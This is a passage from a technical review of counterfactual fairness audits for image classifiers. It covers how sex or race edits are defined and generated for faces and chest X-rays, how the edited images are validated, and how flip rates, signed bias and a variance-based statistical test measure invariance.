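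One reply is to test only the perceived attribute. Weinberger describes Greiner and Rubin's proposal that experiments should change what a decision-maker believes about a person's race, without changing the person. Kusner and colleagues make a similar suggestion. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what they perceive as race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, add that perceiving race brings other beliefs with it. They cite studies in which names that sounded Black led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. Those beliefs should change in the test if they are part of perceiving race and stay fixed if they aren't, so the tester still has to decide what should change. The reply also doesn't obviously apply to chest X-rays, in which human experts can't see race.

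Weinberger replies that such experiments change a signal of race. When researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in the name, those with names typical of White applicants got 50% more callbacks. Whatever race turns out to be, the result matters because employers treat a name as a sign of race. Editing skin tone in a photograph could likewise change a signal of race. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) doubt that this answers the objection. They argue that the reply requires treating schooling, social position and everything else as signals of race, which leaves race with little content beyond appearance and ancestry.

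One proposal is to treat race as a summary of more detailed features, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. A bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson, and also because it is red. The two explanations describe the colour at different levels of detail, so there is no need to change the colour separately from the shade. Changing race then means changing some of the features that make it up. The summary is good if different ways of making the change have similar effects, and poor if, for example, replacing "Harvard" with "Howard" on a résumé has a very different effect from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal".

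An auditor can check whether an image classifier's output depends on the version of the counterfactual by making several defensible versions and comparing the outputs. Classifiers P and Q would both fail this check because their outputs depend on which version of "male" they receive. "The effect of sex on the prediction" then has no single value, and the auditor should report the result for each version separately.

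The replies show that counterfactual tests can be meaningful even if sex and race are social categories, but deciding what should change still takes judgement. Mossé and colleagues give the example of testing for sex discrimination in hiring by sending a man and a woman with similar qualifications to interviews, both in makeup and skirts. Only their sex differs, yet few people would think this a good test, since an employer may treat a man in a skirt very differently from a man in a suit. Jung and colleagues' long-haired man is a milder case of the same problem.

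### Allowing some effects and forbidding others

Path-specific criteria build some of this judgement into the test. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed two. The first uses resolving variables, which the sensitive attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts. Choice of department could be one in the Berkeley admissions example. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute affects it along any path that doesn't pass through a resolving variable.

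The second criterion uses proxies, which are descendants of the attribute that should not influence the prediction. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of Candy Crush, a mobile game, in a model that uses it only to guess a person's sex. If R is a proxy, the absence of proxy discrimination requires

P( prediction | do(R=r) ) = P( prediction | do(R=r') )

for all values r and r'. The criteria have opposite defaults. Under the first, every effect of the attribute is forbidden unless the analyst has excused it, while the second permits every effect that doesn't pass through a named proxy.

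Kilbertus and colleagues also found that a predictor that doesn't receive the attribute may be unable to remove its unwanted effect without discarding useful information. Suppose that one number from a chest X-ray is X = 2A + 3E + U, where A is birth sex, 2A is the shadow of breast tissue, E is lung size and U is noise. Sex also influences lung size, and the analyst accepts that influence but not the shadow's. A predictor that receives only X can remove the shadow's effect only by ignoring X, which also discards lung size. A predictor that also receives A can remove just the shadow by using X − 2A = 3E + U. An image classifier doesn't receive A, but a whole X-ray contains far more than one number and usually reveals the patient's sex, so a network might learn to do the subtraction itself. This is another case in which encoding the attribute could make a model fairer.

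Later work applies the idea to individual cases. Zhang and Bareinboim separated direct, indirect and spurious effects. Under Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness (2019), a decision is fair if it would stay the same had the attribute differed only along the forbidden paths. For the X-ray, the counterfactual image would lose the shadow of breast tissue but keep the original lung size. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had done this in medical image analysis. They point out that the result depends on a correct and complete causal graph. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) attaches the same condition to both of Kilbertus and colleagues' criteria.

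### What to write down first

The auditor should record these choices before generating any images. Otherwise a team that has seen the results can pick the list of features under which its classifier passes. Kasirzadeh and Smart provide questions for this purpose, including what the category is, whom the team consulted about it and what harm the chosen view could do. The table adapts them to the smile classifier and adds the choices about features and paths.

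| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The attribute and its source | Physical sex; the only record is a binary label that annotators assigned from the photograph |
| Who advised on the category, and whom it leaves out | Names of the people consulted; no label for nonbinary or intersex people |
| When the imagined change happens | At the moment of the photograph |
| Features that change | Jawline, capacity to grow a beard |
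| Features that stay fixed | Smile, lighting, pose, makeup |
| Features that could vary in the counterfactual | Beard: one version with and one without |
| Disputed features | Hair length: one version long and one short |
| Effects of the attribute that the classifier may use | None |
| What to report if the versions disagree | The result for each version, with no average |

Factual and ethical entries need different kinds of support. An anatomist can correct the entry on jawlines, but the people accountable for a classifier's decisions should decide whether it may use an effect of sex. For race in chest X-rays, the row for features that change might have to stay empty, because nobody has identified which features reveal race. An auditor then couldn't specify what an image generator should change, however realistic its images are.

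## Producing counterfactual images and checking them

Once an auditor has listed the features that should change, the test needs pictures in which only those features change. Current photo editors can make such changes convincingly for faces, but a convincing picture may still be the wrong one for a fairness test.

### How ImageCFGen redraws a face

ImageCFGen, the method of Dash and colleagues, keeps the causal model of the attributes separate from the networks that handle the picture. The auditor supplies a graph, such as one in which youth affects grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses. Labelled photographs then provide estimates of how strongly each attribute depends on its causes. Making a young face old takes four steps:

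1. An encoder network takes the photograph x and its attributes a, and outputs a list of numbers z, called the latent code. This code should capture everything the attributes leave out, such as pose and background.
2. The attribute model removes any arrows that point to "young" and sets "young" to 0.
3. The attribute model updates the descendants of "young" level by level, changing each one only after all its causes. It reuses the noise inferred for this person.
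4. A generator network draws a new picture from the old code z and the updated attributes.

If E is the encoder, G the generator and a_c the updated attributes, the counterfactual image is G(E(x, a), a_c).

The third step depends on an assumption that the photographs can't test. Suppose 2% of young people and 40% of old people in the photographs have grey hair. One possible equation gives each person a single random number between 0 and 1, and makes their hair grey if the number is below 0.02 in youth or below 0.40 in old age. A young person with grey hair would then certainly have grey hair when old. Another equation draws a separate number for each age, so that young person would have only a 40% chance of grey hair in old age. Both equations fit the photographs equally well, and the first is more believable only because of what we know about hair.

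Dash and colleagues train the encoder and generator against a third network, the discriminator. It receives either a real photograph with the code the encoder produced from it, or a generated picture with the code the generator made it from. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the two kinds of pair, while the encoder and generator are trained to make it misclassify them.

If the attributes stay the same, the generator should return the original photograph, but at first these reconstructions were poor. A better generator and extra training for the encoder reduced the mean squared error on CelebA from 0.177 to 0.103, but visible differences remained. Dash and colleagues therefore compare the classifier's output for the counterfactual with its output for the reconstruction instead of the photograph. Both images come from the same generator and the same latent code, so they share most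 of the blur. However, this tests the classifier on generated faces, which it may treat differently from photographs.

Dash and colleagues also showed 66 people ten pairs of images, each with a reconstruction and a counterfactual, and asked them to pick the edited one. The participants got 5.15 right on average, where guessing would give 5. The counterfactuals evidently looked no more artificial than the reconstructions, but Dash and colleagues did not ask whether the right features had changed. They prove that their method produces the true counterfactual if its three parts match the true equations. They call the method a prototype that is not suitable for deployment.

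### Latent directions, DeepSCM and text prompts

Denton and colleagues also turned each photograph into a latent code. Their generator had no separate input for attributes, so to add makeup they moved the code in a straight line in the direction associated with makeup. Joo and Kärkkäinen, in *Gender Slopes* (2020), used a network that receives the attributes separately from the rest of the image, so the user can adjust one attribute directly. Dash and colleagues object that neither method models how one attribute affects another.

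Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker introduced DeepSCM in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*. It has a causal model and follows the same steps as ImageCFGen. It generates images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress a picture into a short random code and rebuild it. Dash and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits, where they could measure the result. DeepSCM was more accurate at changing stroke thickness (a median error of 0.253, against 0.408), while ImageCFGen was more accurate at changing brightness (10.7, against 12.5). On CelebA, DeepSCM changed hair and skin colour only partly and failed to add a fringe. But Dash and colleagues had to adapt DeepSCM to faces themselves, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

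Diffusion models produce sharper faces. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting with noise and removing a little at a time. InstructPix2Pix, the diffusion editor that Jung and colleagues used, also takes a photograph and a written instruction as input. They gave it the instruction "turn the woman into a man", or the reverse, and ran it for 50 steps. One setting controls how closely the result follows the photograph, and another controls how strongly it follows the instruction. The editor can also change age or skin colour without retraining. However, it uses no causal graph, so the user can't specify in advance which features count as part of being a man.

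Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, call any edit that preserves the subject's identity an image counterfactual, and reserve the term causal counterfactual for one derived from a causal model. They compare three ways to set the attributes before drawing the picture. A deterministic method changes the chosen attribute and keeps the rest. An undirected method also updates whatever correlates with it, and a causal method updates only its descendants. If age causes grey hair, the methods give these results:

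| Requested change | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a young face old | Hair stays dark | Hair may turn grey | Hair may turn grey |
| Turn a young person's hair grey | Face stays young | Face may become old | Face stays young |

Only the causal method handles both requests correctly, and it needs a correct causal graph to do so. InstructPix2Pix seems closest to the undirected method, because Jung and colleagues found that it tended to remove makeup when it changed feminine features.

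### Causal generators in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on causal image generators uses chest X-rays and flow matching, in which a network learns a path from noise to images. The abduction step follows this path backwards to turn an X-ray into noise. The model then changes the attributes and follows the path forwards to produce the counterfactual.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, compared such a model with the generator from *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), a VAE with several layers of latent code. They tested how well a classifier could read each attribute from the edited X-rays. When the older generator changed a patient's sex, the classifier's AUC for race differed by 11.4 points from its value on real X-rays. With the new model, the difference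 was 0.6 points. An audit can't isolate the effect of sex if the edit also disturbs the signs of race. The new model was slightly worse than the older one at preserving age.

Few hospitals have enough labelled images to train a generator from scratch. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapt an existing generator by training a small set of added weights. Their model, RadCF, produced controlled changes of sex using only 10% of the new dataset's training images. They contrast this with text-driven editing, in which a general-purpose image model altered the whole X-ray and an editing model built for radiology needed the user to mark the area to change.

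They also compared RadCF with three other generators at changing the view (the direction from which the X-ray was taken). The table shows how often a detector's output matched the requested view, the patient's original sex and the original effusion status (whether there was fluid around the lungs).

| Generator | View changed | Sex preserved | Effusion preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered VAE | 97.6% | 73.4% | 70.6% |
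| Diffusion | 95.7% | 95.3% | 75.9% |
| Flow on pixels | 98.4% | 93.1% | 76.2% |
| RadCF | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.6% |

RadCF was best at changing the view but not at preserving sex or effusion. Some mismatches are probably detector errors. The last column is still a concern for anyone auditing an effusion classifier, because the classifier's prediction should change if an edit adds or removes fluid.

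Real X-rays and faces have no true counterfactuals to compare against, so some benchmarks use artificial data. *Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching* (2026) uses coloured pictures of the digits 1 and 6, in which a number C between 0 and 1 sets the colour. A picture with C = 0.9 has an 88% chance of showing a 6, and one with C = 0.1 has a 12% chance. If every picture showed a 6, all colours would be equally common, so a generator that copies the correlation between digit and colour gives its sixes the wrong colours. The benchmark measures the distance between the generated set and a correct set but doesn't compare individual pictures, so a generator that swapped colours among the digits could still score well.

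### How 720 edits became 230

For faces, Jung and colleagues relied on human judgement. They took test photographs from CelebA and LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and used InstructPix2Pix to change each person's sex. This gave 720 pairs for CelebA, with blond hair as the label to predict, and 632 pairs for LFW, with smiling as the label. They balanced the photographs by sex and label, so blond men, who are rare in CelebA, made up about a quarter of the CelebA pairs.

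To decide what counts as a correct edit, they had GPT-4o list 20 masculine and feminine features, and fairness experts helped them choose nine:

- facial hair, hairline and skin texture
- jawline, chin shape and Adam's apple
- brow ridge, cheekbones and lip fullness

The tenth criterion, makeup, isn't a sex characteristic, but it was included because the annotators would otherwise have rejected many edits merely for removing it. Five annotators then marked each pair correct or incorrect, and a pair needed at least three "correct" votes to stay. This left 230 pairs for CelebA (32%) and 144 for LFW (23%), which form the datasets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

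Five other annotators checked the surviving pairs. A majority judged that the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6% of the LFW-CF pairs, and had preserved other features in 96.0% and 93.8%. The only other features they rated were blond hair, grey hair and smiling. They didn't rate hair length, pose, apparent age or whether the face still looked like the same person, although the earlier annotators had been told to check that other facial characteristics stayed the same.

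The high scores also describe only the edits that were kept, and discarding the rest can bias an audit. The kept faces are those that InstructPix2Pix can edit well, and a classifier may behave differently on the others. Suppose its prediction changes for 10% of the 230 CelebA-CF pairs, or 23 faces. With valid edits, the prediction could have changed for none or all of the other 490 faces, so the rate for the full 720 could be anywhere from 3% to 71%. The extremes are unlikely, but the discarded edits can't be used to narrow the range because they aren't valid counterfactuals.

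In CelebA, the annotators rejected 57% of the edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man. This leaves about two women for every man. If predictions changed for 4% of the women and 16% of the men, a balanced set would give a rate of 10%, but this one would give about 8%. An auditor can correct for that by weighting the two groups equally. (For LFW, Jung and colleagues give rejection rates of 70% for women and 69% for men. These don't fit their other figures, since keeping 144 of 632 pairs means losing 77%.)

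Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as unusual lighting or a turned head. It is better to edit each rejected photograph again with different settings until the annotators accept a version. If some photographs still fail, the auditor can at least report how they differ from the accepted ones.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Human checks are slow, and people may not know what to look for in X-rays. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) instead measures three properties that counterfactuals should have according to Pearl's theory.

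- **Composition:** if the generator sets sex to the value it already has, the picture should stay the same.
- **Effectiveness:** if the generator sets sex to a new value, the picture should show that value.
- **Reversibility:** if the generator changes sex and then changes it back, the original picture should return.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives formulas for composition, reversibility and effectiveness. Let F(x, a, a') be the image that the generator produces from image x when the attributes change from a to a'. The composition error is the distance between x and F(x, a, a). The reversibility error is the distance between x and F(F(x, a, a'), a', a). The effectiveness score depends on how well the attributes that a trained detector detects in F(x, a, a') match a'.

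A generator can do well on some of these checks and still be useless. Monteiro and colleagues included two such generators in a test on coloured digits, where the task was to change the digit:

| Generator | Composition error | Requested digit shown | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original picture | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the original picture | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |

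In a fairness audit, a generator that returned the original picture unchanged would make every classifier look perfectly invariant. If the generator ignored the original, the audit would be comparing each person with someone else. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the best generator can't be identified from the three scores unless one generator is clearly better on all of them.

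Making the requested change (effectiveness) usually conflicts with preserving the original image (composition), so models rarely do both well. Monteiro and colleagues showed this by adding and removing smiles on CelebA faces. When their model inferred all 42 of its latent variables from the photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the effectiveness score was 0.85 out of 1. When it inferred only eight, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

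The effectiveness score also depends on the detector's accuracy. In the digit test, a detector trained on data with no correlation between colour and digit identified 99.2% of digits correctly, while one trained on correlated data identified only 90.7%. Resampling the data to break the correlation raised this to 96.7%, but resampling works only if every combination occurs in the data. A sex detector trained on CelebA could similarly learn to rely on makeup, and would then count the removal of makeup as a successful change of sex. Monteiro and colleagues found that biased detectors hardly affected the ranking of the generators, so their scores can still help someone choose a generator, but are less reliable for checking whether the edits are correct.

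Reversibility isn't always desirable either. Turning a bearded man into a woman removes the beard, and her picture may not show how thick it was. A generator that restores the beard exactly must have hidden that information in her face. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that the check is valid only if the attributes and the image together determine the noise, which is hard to establish for real images.

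### Perfect scores for the wrong counterfactual

Even a generator with perfect scores on all three checks may produce false counterfactuals. The two equations for the one-pixel image show why. Changing A from 0 to 1 gives:

| Pixel value when A = 0 | Original equation | Rival equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |

A generator could be built for each equation. Both generators would leave the pixel unchanged when A stays the same and restore it when A changes and changes back, so their composition and reversibility errors would be zero. Both would also produce the values 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often, so any detector would give them the same effectiveness score. But the classifier that outputs "yes" for odd values would have a flip rate of 0% with the generator for the original equation and 100% with the one for the rival.

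This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning the data don't determine the answer. The three checks can't solve it because the properties they measure hold in every causal model, including false ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that good scores are not evidence of causal validity, and criticise earlier image generators for lacking any argument that their counterfactuals were identifiable.

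They solve this by adding assumptions. For a single number, it is enough to assume that changing group preserves rank, so a woman at the 70th percentile among women would be at the 70th percentile among men. This excludes the rival equation, which turns the lowest value into the highest. In Silva's bell-curve example, it amounts to assuming that ρ is 1.

Images have no natural ranking, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport, which turns noise into images with the least total movement. They also assume the noise is independent of the attributes. Once the noise distribution is fixed, each group has only one such mapping, so each image has a single counterfactual. In a test with points on ellipses, where they knew the true counterfactuals, the average error was 0.76% with optimal transport and 2.30% without it.

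Nobody can run that test on X-rays. On those images, optimal transport gave better results for changes of race but worse ones for changes of disease. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the noise may not be independent of the attributes after all, or that their approximation was too rough. Nothing guarantees, either, that bodies differ between groups by the least possible movement of pixels. An auditor who relies on this assumption should state it alongside the causal graph.

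### How faulty images distort the verdict

Some faults make a classifier look less fair than it is, and others make it look fairer.

| Fault | Likely effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| The edit barely changes the person's sex | Too few predictions change, so the classifier looks fairer |
| The edit removes makeup | The classifier may look biased by sex when it responds to makeup |
| The face drifts towards a different person | Predictions change for unrelated reasons, so the classifier looks less fair |
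| Only the edited picture is blurred | The classifier may respond to the blur and look less fair |
| Both pictures are blurred | Details that would have changed the prediction may be lost, so the classifier looks fairer |
| The edit changes the smile itself | A correct change of prediction counts as unfair |

The last fault affects even a perfect classifier. If the edits added or removed a smile in 5% of the pairs, a classifier that always recognised smiles correctly would have a flip rate of 5%.

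Makeup is a realistic concern because Jung and colleagues accepted edits that removed it, and Denton and colleagues' smile classifier missed more smiles on faces without heavy makeup. When an edit turns a woman with makeup into a man without it, such a classifier might switch from "smiling" to "not smiling" even if it ignores jawlines and beards. The effect of makeup could also cancel the effect of those features and hide a real response to sex. To separate the two effects, an auditor can remove the makeup from the woman's photograph and compare the man with that version.

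Identity drift can build up over repeated edits. When Monteiro and colleagues passed digits through their VAE ten times without requesting any change, the composition error rose from 6.0 to 17.4, close to the 19.0 for the generator that ignored the original image. Auditors should therefore make each version directly from the original photograph, not from an edited copy.

To detect drift and blur, an auditor can run each photograph through the generator with its attributes unchanged and see how many predictions change. Suppose 7% change in this control and 10% change when the generator also switches the person's sex. To measure the effect of sex, the auditor should compare the two generated pictures with each other, as Dash and colleagues do. Subtracting 7% from 10% can give the wrong answer, because the generator may have changed some predictions that the switch then changed back.

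## Measuring and testing invariance

An auditor can run the classifier on both images in each counterfactual pair and compare the outputs. Different summaries of the same pairs can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Flip rate, score change and signed bias

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two images get different classes:

flip rate = P( f(X(a)) ≠ f(X(a')) )

Jung and colleagues call it counterfactual disparity. A counterfactually invariant classifier has a flip rate of zero. (In research on counterfactual explanations, the aim is to find a small edit that does change the prediction, so a high flip rate means success. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports a rate of 96.15% as its best result for an age classifier.)

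The mean score change uses the classifier's score, here between 0 and 1, instead of its final answer. It is calculated by subtracting the score for X(a) from the score for X(a') and averaging the differences. Positive and negative differences cancel in this average unless the auditor takes their absolute values first.

Dash and colleagues use a third measure, which counts the flips in each direction:

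signed bias = p(0→1) − p(1→0)

Here p(0→1) is the share of all pairs in which the edit changes the output from 0 to 1, and p(1→0) is the share in which it changes the output from 1 to 0. Signed bias runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the edit changes more outputs from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0. It equals the mean score change computed from the final outputs, 0 and 1, instead of the scores.

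Suppose a smile classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives these scores to four pairs:

| Pair | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Change of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | "not smiling" to "smiling" |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | "smiling" to "not smiling" |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | none |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |

The flip rate is 50%, but the signed bias is 0 because the two flips go in opposite directions. The mean score change is −0.075, and the mean absolute change is 0.095. The largest change, in pair 3, doesn't count towards the flip rate because both scores are above the threshold. It would still matter if people used the score itself, as when a hospital uses risk scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

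Some attributes, such as age, have many values. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, generate a series of images in which the attribute varies and average the absolute score change from each image to the next. If a face's score goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and back to 0.4 as the person ages, comparing only the youngest and oldest images shows no change, while Li and Xu's average is 0.2.

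### The audit of the "attractive" classifier

Dash and colleagues sampled 10,000 test images from CelebA to audit their attractiveness classifier. For each edit, they used only faces that lacked the edited attribute and took each face's reconstruction as the baseline.

| Edit | Flip rate | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
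| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. If q is the share of flips towards "attractive", the signed bias is the flip rate times (2q − 1). For black hair and pale skin this gives 0.180 × 0.874 = 0.157, which matches the reported 0.158 apart from rounding.

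Dash and colleagues call a bias significant if it is larger than 0.05 in either direction, and only the three edits that include pale skin exceed this limit. Subtracting the bias for each hair colour alone from the bias for that colour with pale skin gives an estimate of what pale skin adds: 0.140 for black hair, 0.093 for blond and 0.123 for brown. These figures are approximate, because each edit used a slightly different set of faces, but they all show a bias towards pale skin.

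The paper's text probably gives the wrong direction of bias for blond hair and pale skin. It reports that 74% of the flips went from "attractive" to "not attractive", which would make the bias negative. But the table lists 73.8% going from "not attractive" to "attractive" and a positive bias, and a later table also shows a positive bias for the original classifier on this edit.

In a separate audit of age, Dash and colleagues allowed the age edits to change hair and eyeglasses too. Making young faces old gave a signed bias of −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087. Both results show a preference for youth, but pooling equal numbers of the two edits would give a bias of about −0.025, which is within the 0.05 limit. The same cancellation can occur in an audit of sex that edits faces in both directions. Signed measures make sense only if every pair is compared in the same direction, for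 example from the female version to the male one, regardless of which is the original photograph.

### Does zero bias imply counterfactual fairness?

Dash and colleagues say that a classifier with zero signed bias is counterfactually fair, and they give a proof. Its first step is correct. Adding the share of pairs that get a 1 both times to p(0→1) gives the share of counterfactuals that get a 1, and adding it to p(1→0) gives the share of reconstructions that do. Therefore

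signed bias = P( output 1 on the counterfactuals ) − P( output 1 on the reconstructions )

Both probabilities are averages over all the images. The proof then replaces them with the probabilities in Kusner and colleagues' definition, which condition on one person's picture and attributes. This step is invalid because opposite flips cancel in an average, as they did in pairs 1 and 2 of the smile classifier.

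In the audit, brightening the pictures changed 19.2% of the labels, but the signed bias was −0.001. Brightness isn't a sensitive attribute, but the same numbers for sex or skin colour would mean that the classifier treated almost one person in five differently because of that attribute.

Zero signed bias establishes only that the overall rate of positive predictions would stay the same if everyone received the edit. This answers the question about interventions on a population. A counterfactually fair classifier never flips, so it has zero signed bias. A large signed bias is therefore evidence against invariance, but a small one is not evidence for it. Requiring zero bias on every image separately would repair the proof, but that is the same as requiring a flip rate of zero.

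### Reconstructions and unrelated edits

A flip rate is hard to interpret without a control, because even trivial edits change some predictions. In the audit of attractiveness, mirroring the picture flipped 7.3% of the labels. Mirroring shouldn't affect how attractive a face is, so these flips presumably come from faces with scores near the threshold. The 10.3% flip rate for black hair is only 3 percentage points higher than this control.

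The direction of the flips helps show whether the classifier is biased towards an attribute. An edit unrelated to the label tends to flip borderline faces both ways in similar numbers, as mirroring and brightening did, while a bias flips most of them one way. The edits that give faces black or brown hair and pale skin stand out because they flip many labels, over nine tenths of them towards "attractive".

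Comparing edited images with reconstructions also removes flips caused by the traces that the generator leaves on every picture. Jung and colleagues compare each edited image with the original photograph. An ordinary classifier of blond hair flipped on 10.26% of their CelebA pairs, and an ordinary smile classifier flipped on 18.06% of their LFW pairs. Some of these flips may be responses to the editor's side effects, such as the removal of makeup, but we can't tell how many from the figures alone.

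Jung and colleagues also edited hair length in CelebA photographs, which flipped 15.27% of the blond-hair classifier's predictions. In their causal model, hair length isn't an effect of sex, so these flips don't count against invariance to sex, but they do show that the classifier is sensitive to more than hair color. The gap between 15.27% and 10.26% is harder to interpret because a different editor produced each set of images.

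An ideal control edit would use the same generator as the test edit and change about as much of the image, but alter something irrelevant to both the label and the attribute, such as the background behind a face. If the generator uses random noise, the auditor should also produce two versions with the same sex but different noise. Any change in the classifier's prediction between those two versions is caused by the generator.

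### How many pairs are enough?

A flip rate from a sample also has a margin of error. For a flip rate p measured on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

CelebA-CF has 230 pairs, so a flip rate of 10% would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.09/230), or about 4 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The 18.06% flip rate on the 144 LFW pairs has a margin of about 6 points. Reducing the margin for a 10% flip rate to 2 points takes about 865 pairs, and 1 point takes almost 3,500.

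The formula fails when no predictions flip, because it then gives a margin of zero. If none of 230 predictions flipped, the true flip rate could still be as high as 1.3% at the same confidence level, and no finite number of pairs can prove exact invariance.

To compare two classifiers on the same pairs, the auditor needs to keep the result for each face, not only the totals. Suppose the first classifier flips on 23 of the 230 faces (10%) and the second on 14 (6%). If both flip on the same 12 faces, the first flips alone on 11 and the second alone on two. If the classifiers were equally prone to flip, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the second is better. If they have no flipped faces in common, the split is 23 to 14. One at least that uneven would occur by chance about 19% of the time, so the evidence is much weaker.

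Signed bias has its own margin of error. Each pair contributes 1, 0 or −1, so the variance per pair is the flip rate minus the square of the bias. For black hair in Dash and colleagues' audit, this is 0.103 − 0.018² ≈ 0.103. Even if only 5,000 faces remained after they removed those that already had black hair, the 95% margin would be about 0.009. The bias of 0.018 is therefore probably not due to chance, although it is below the minimum size their rule sets for significance.

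These margins assume that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs made from photographs of one celebrity provide less information than pairs from ten different people, so the auditor should estimate the margin by resampling people instead of photographs. The margins also don't cover bias in the choice of pairs, such as bias from excluding the edits that annotators rejected for CelebA-CF.

### A test built on variance

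Ma and colleagues turn the comparison of outputs into a statistical test for chest X-ray classifiers, with self-reported race as the sensitive attribute. Their definition requires the average prediction to be the same across races when the other features Z are held fixed.

Take one patient's features and let m(a) be the expected prediction when race is set to a. If the classifier is invariant, m(a) is the same for every race, so its variance across races is zero. If it differs between races, the variance is positive. A variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

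variance of m(A) = E[ m(A)² ] − ( E[ m(A) ] )²

Suppose two races are equally likely and have expected predictions of 0.3 and 0.5. The mean of their squares is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, and the square of their mean is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is the difference, 0.01. If both expected predictions were 0.4, both terms would be 0.16 and the variance would be zero.

The test averages both terms over many patients and checks whether the two averages are equal. Variances are never negative, so the effects on different patients can't cancel. If changing the race raises one patient's prediction from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.3, the mean change is zero, but each patient adds 0.01 to the sum of the variances. The variance also works for three or more races without a separate comparison for each pair.

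When a classifier's answer is always 0 or 1 and the attribute has two equally likely values, the average variance is a quarter of the flip rate. A pair that flips has a variance of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and a pair that doesn't flip has a variance of 0. A flip rate of 10% therefore corresponds to an average variance of 0.025.

Ma and colleagues estimate the two terms from generated images by writing each square as a product. The first term multiplies the classifier's prediction for one version of an X-ray by the average prediction implied by the classifier's class probabilities for that version. The second should multiply the same prediction by an average over the versions for all races.

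The formula in the revised version of the paper has a mistake in the second term. It multiplies each prediction by the average prediction for the same race, then sums the products. In the example, this gives 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 instead of 0.16. For the invariant classifier with two expected predictions of 0.4, it gives 0.32, while the first term is 0.16, so a test using this formula would reject an invariant classifier. Implementing the test from the variance avoids this error.

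The identity above assumes that a prediction is a random draw from the class probabilities. If the prediction is instead the final answer after applying a threshold, the difference between the two terms becomes the covariance between answer and score, which is nonzero only for patients whose diagnosis flips. If only scores above 0.5 count as "yes", scores of 0.3 and 0.5 both give "no" and the difference is zero. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give "no" (0) and "yes" (1), so the first term is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the difference is 0.05.

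### From X-ray to p-value

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on chest X-rays. It turns each X-ray into a code, and a further network alters the code to remove as much information about race as it can.
2. For each test X-ray, generate a version for every race in the study (Asian, Black and White).
3. Run the classifier on all the versions and compute the two terms.
4. Apply a paired t-test, which asks whether the average difference between the terms is too large to be a matter of chance. If the p-value is below 0.05, reject invariance.

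A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the classifier were invariant. Step 2 includes a version with the patient's own race, so the test compares generated images only with each other.

Ma and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data, for which they could compute the true counterfactuals. They trained 1,000 classifiers of many kinds, such as decision trees and support vector machines, on lists of numbers instead of images. They then tried the test on two collections of real chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each collection, they used 100 classifiers that detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion).

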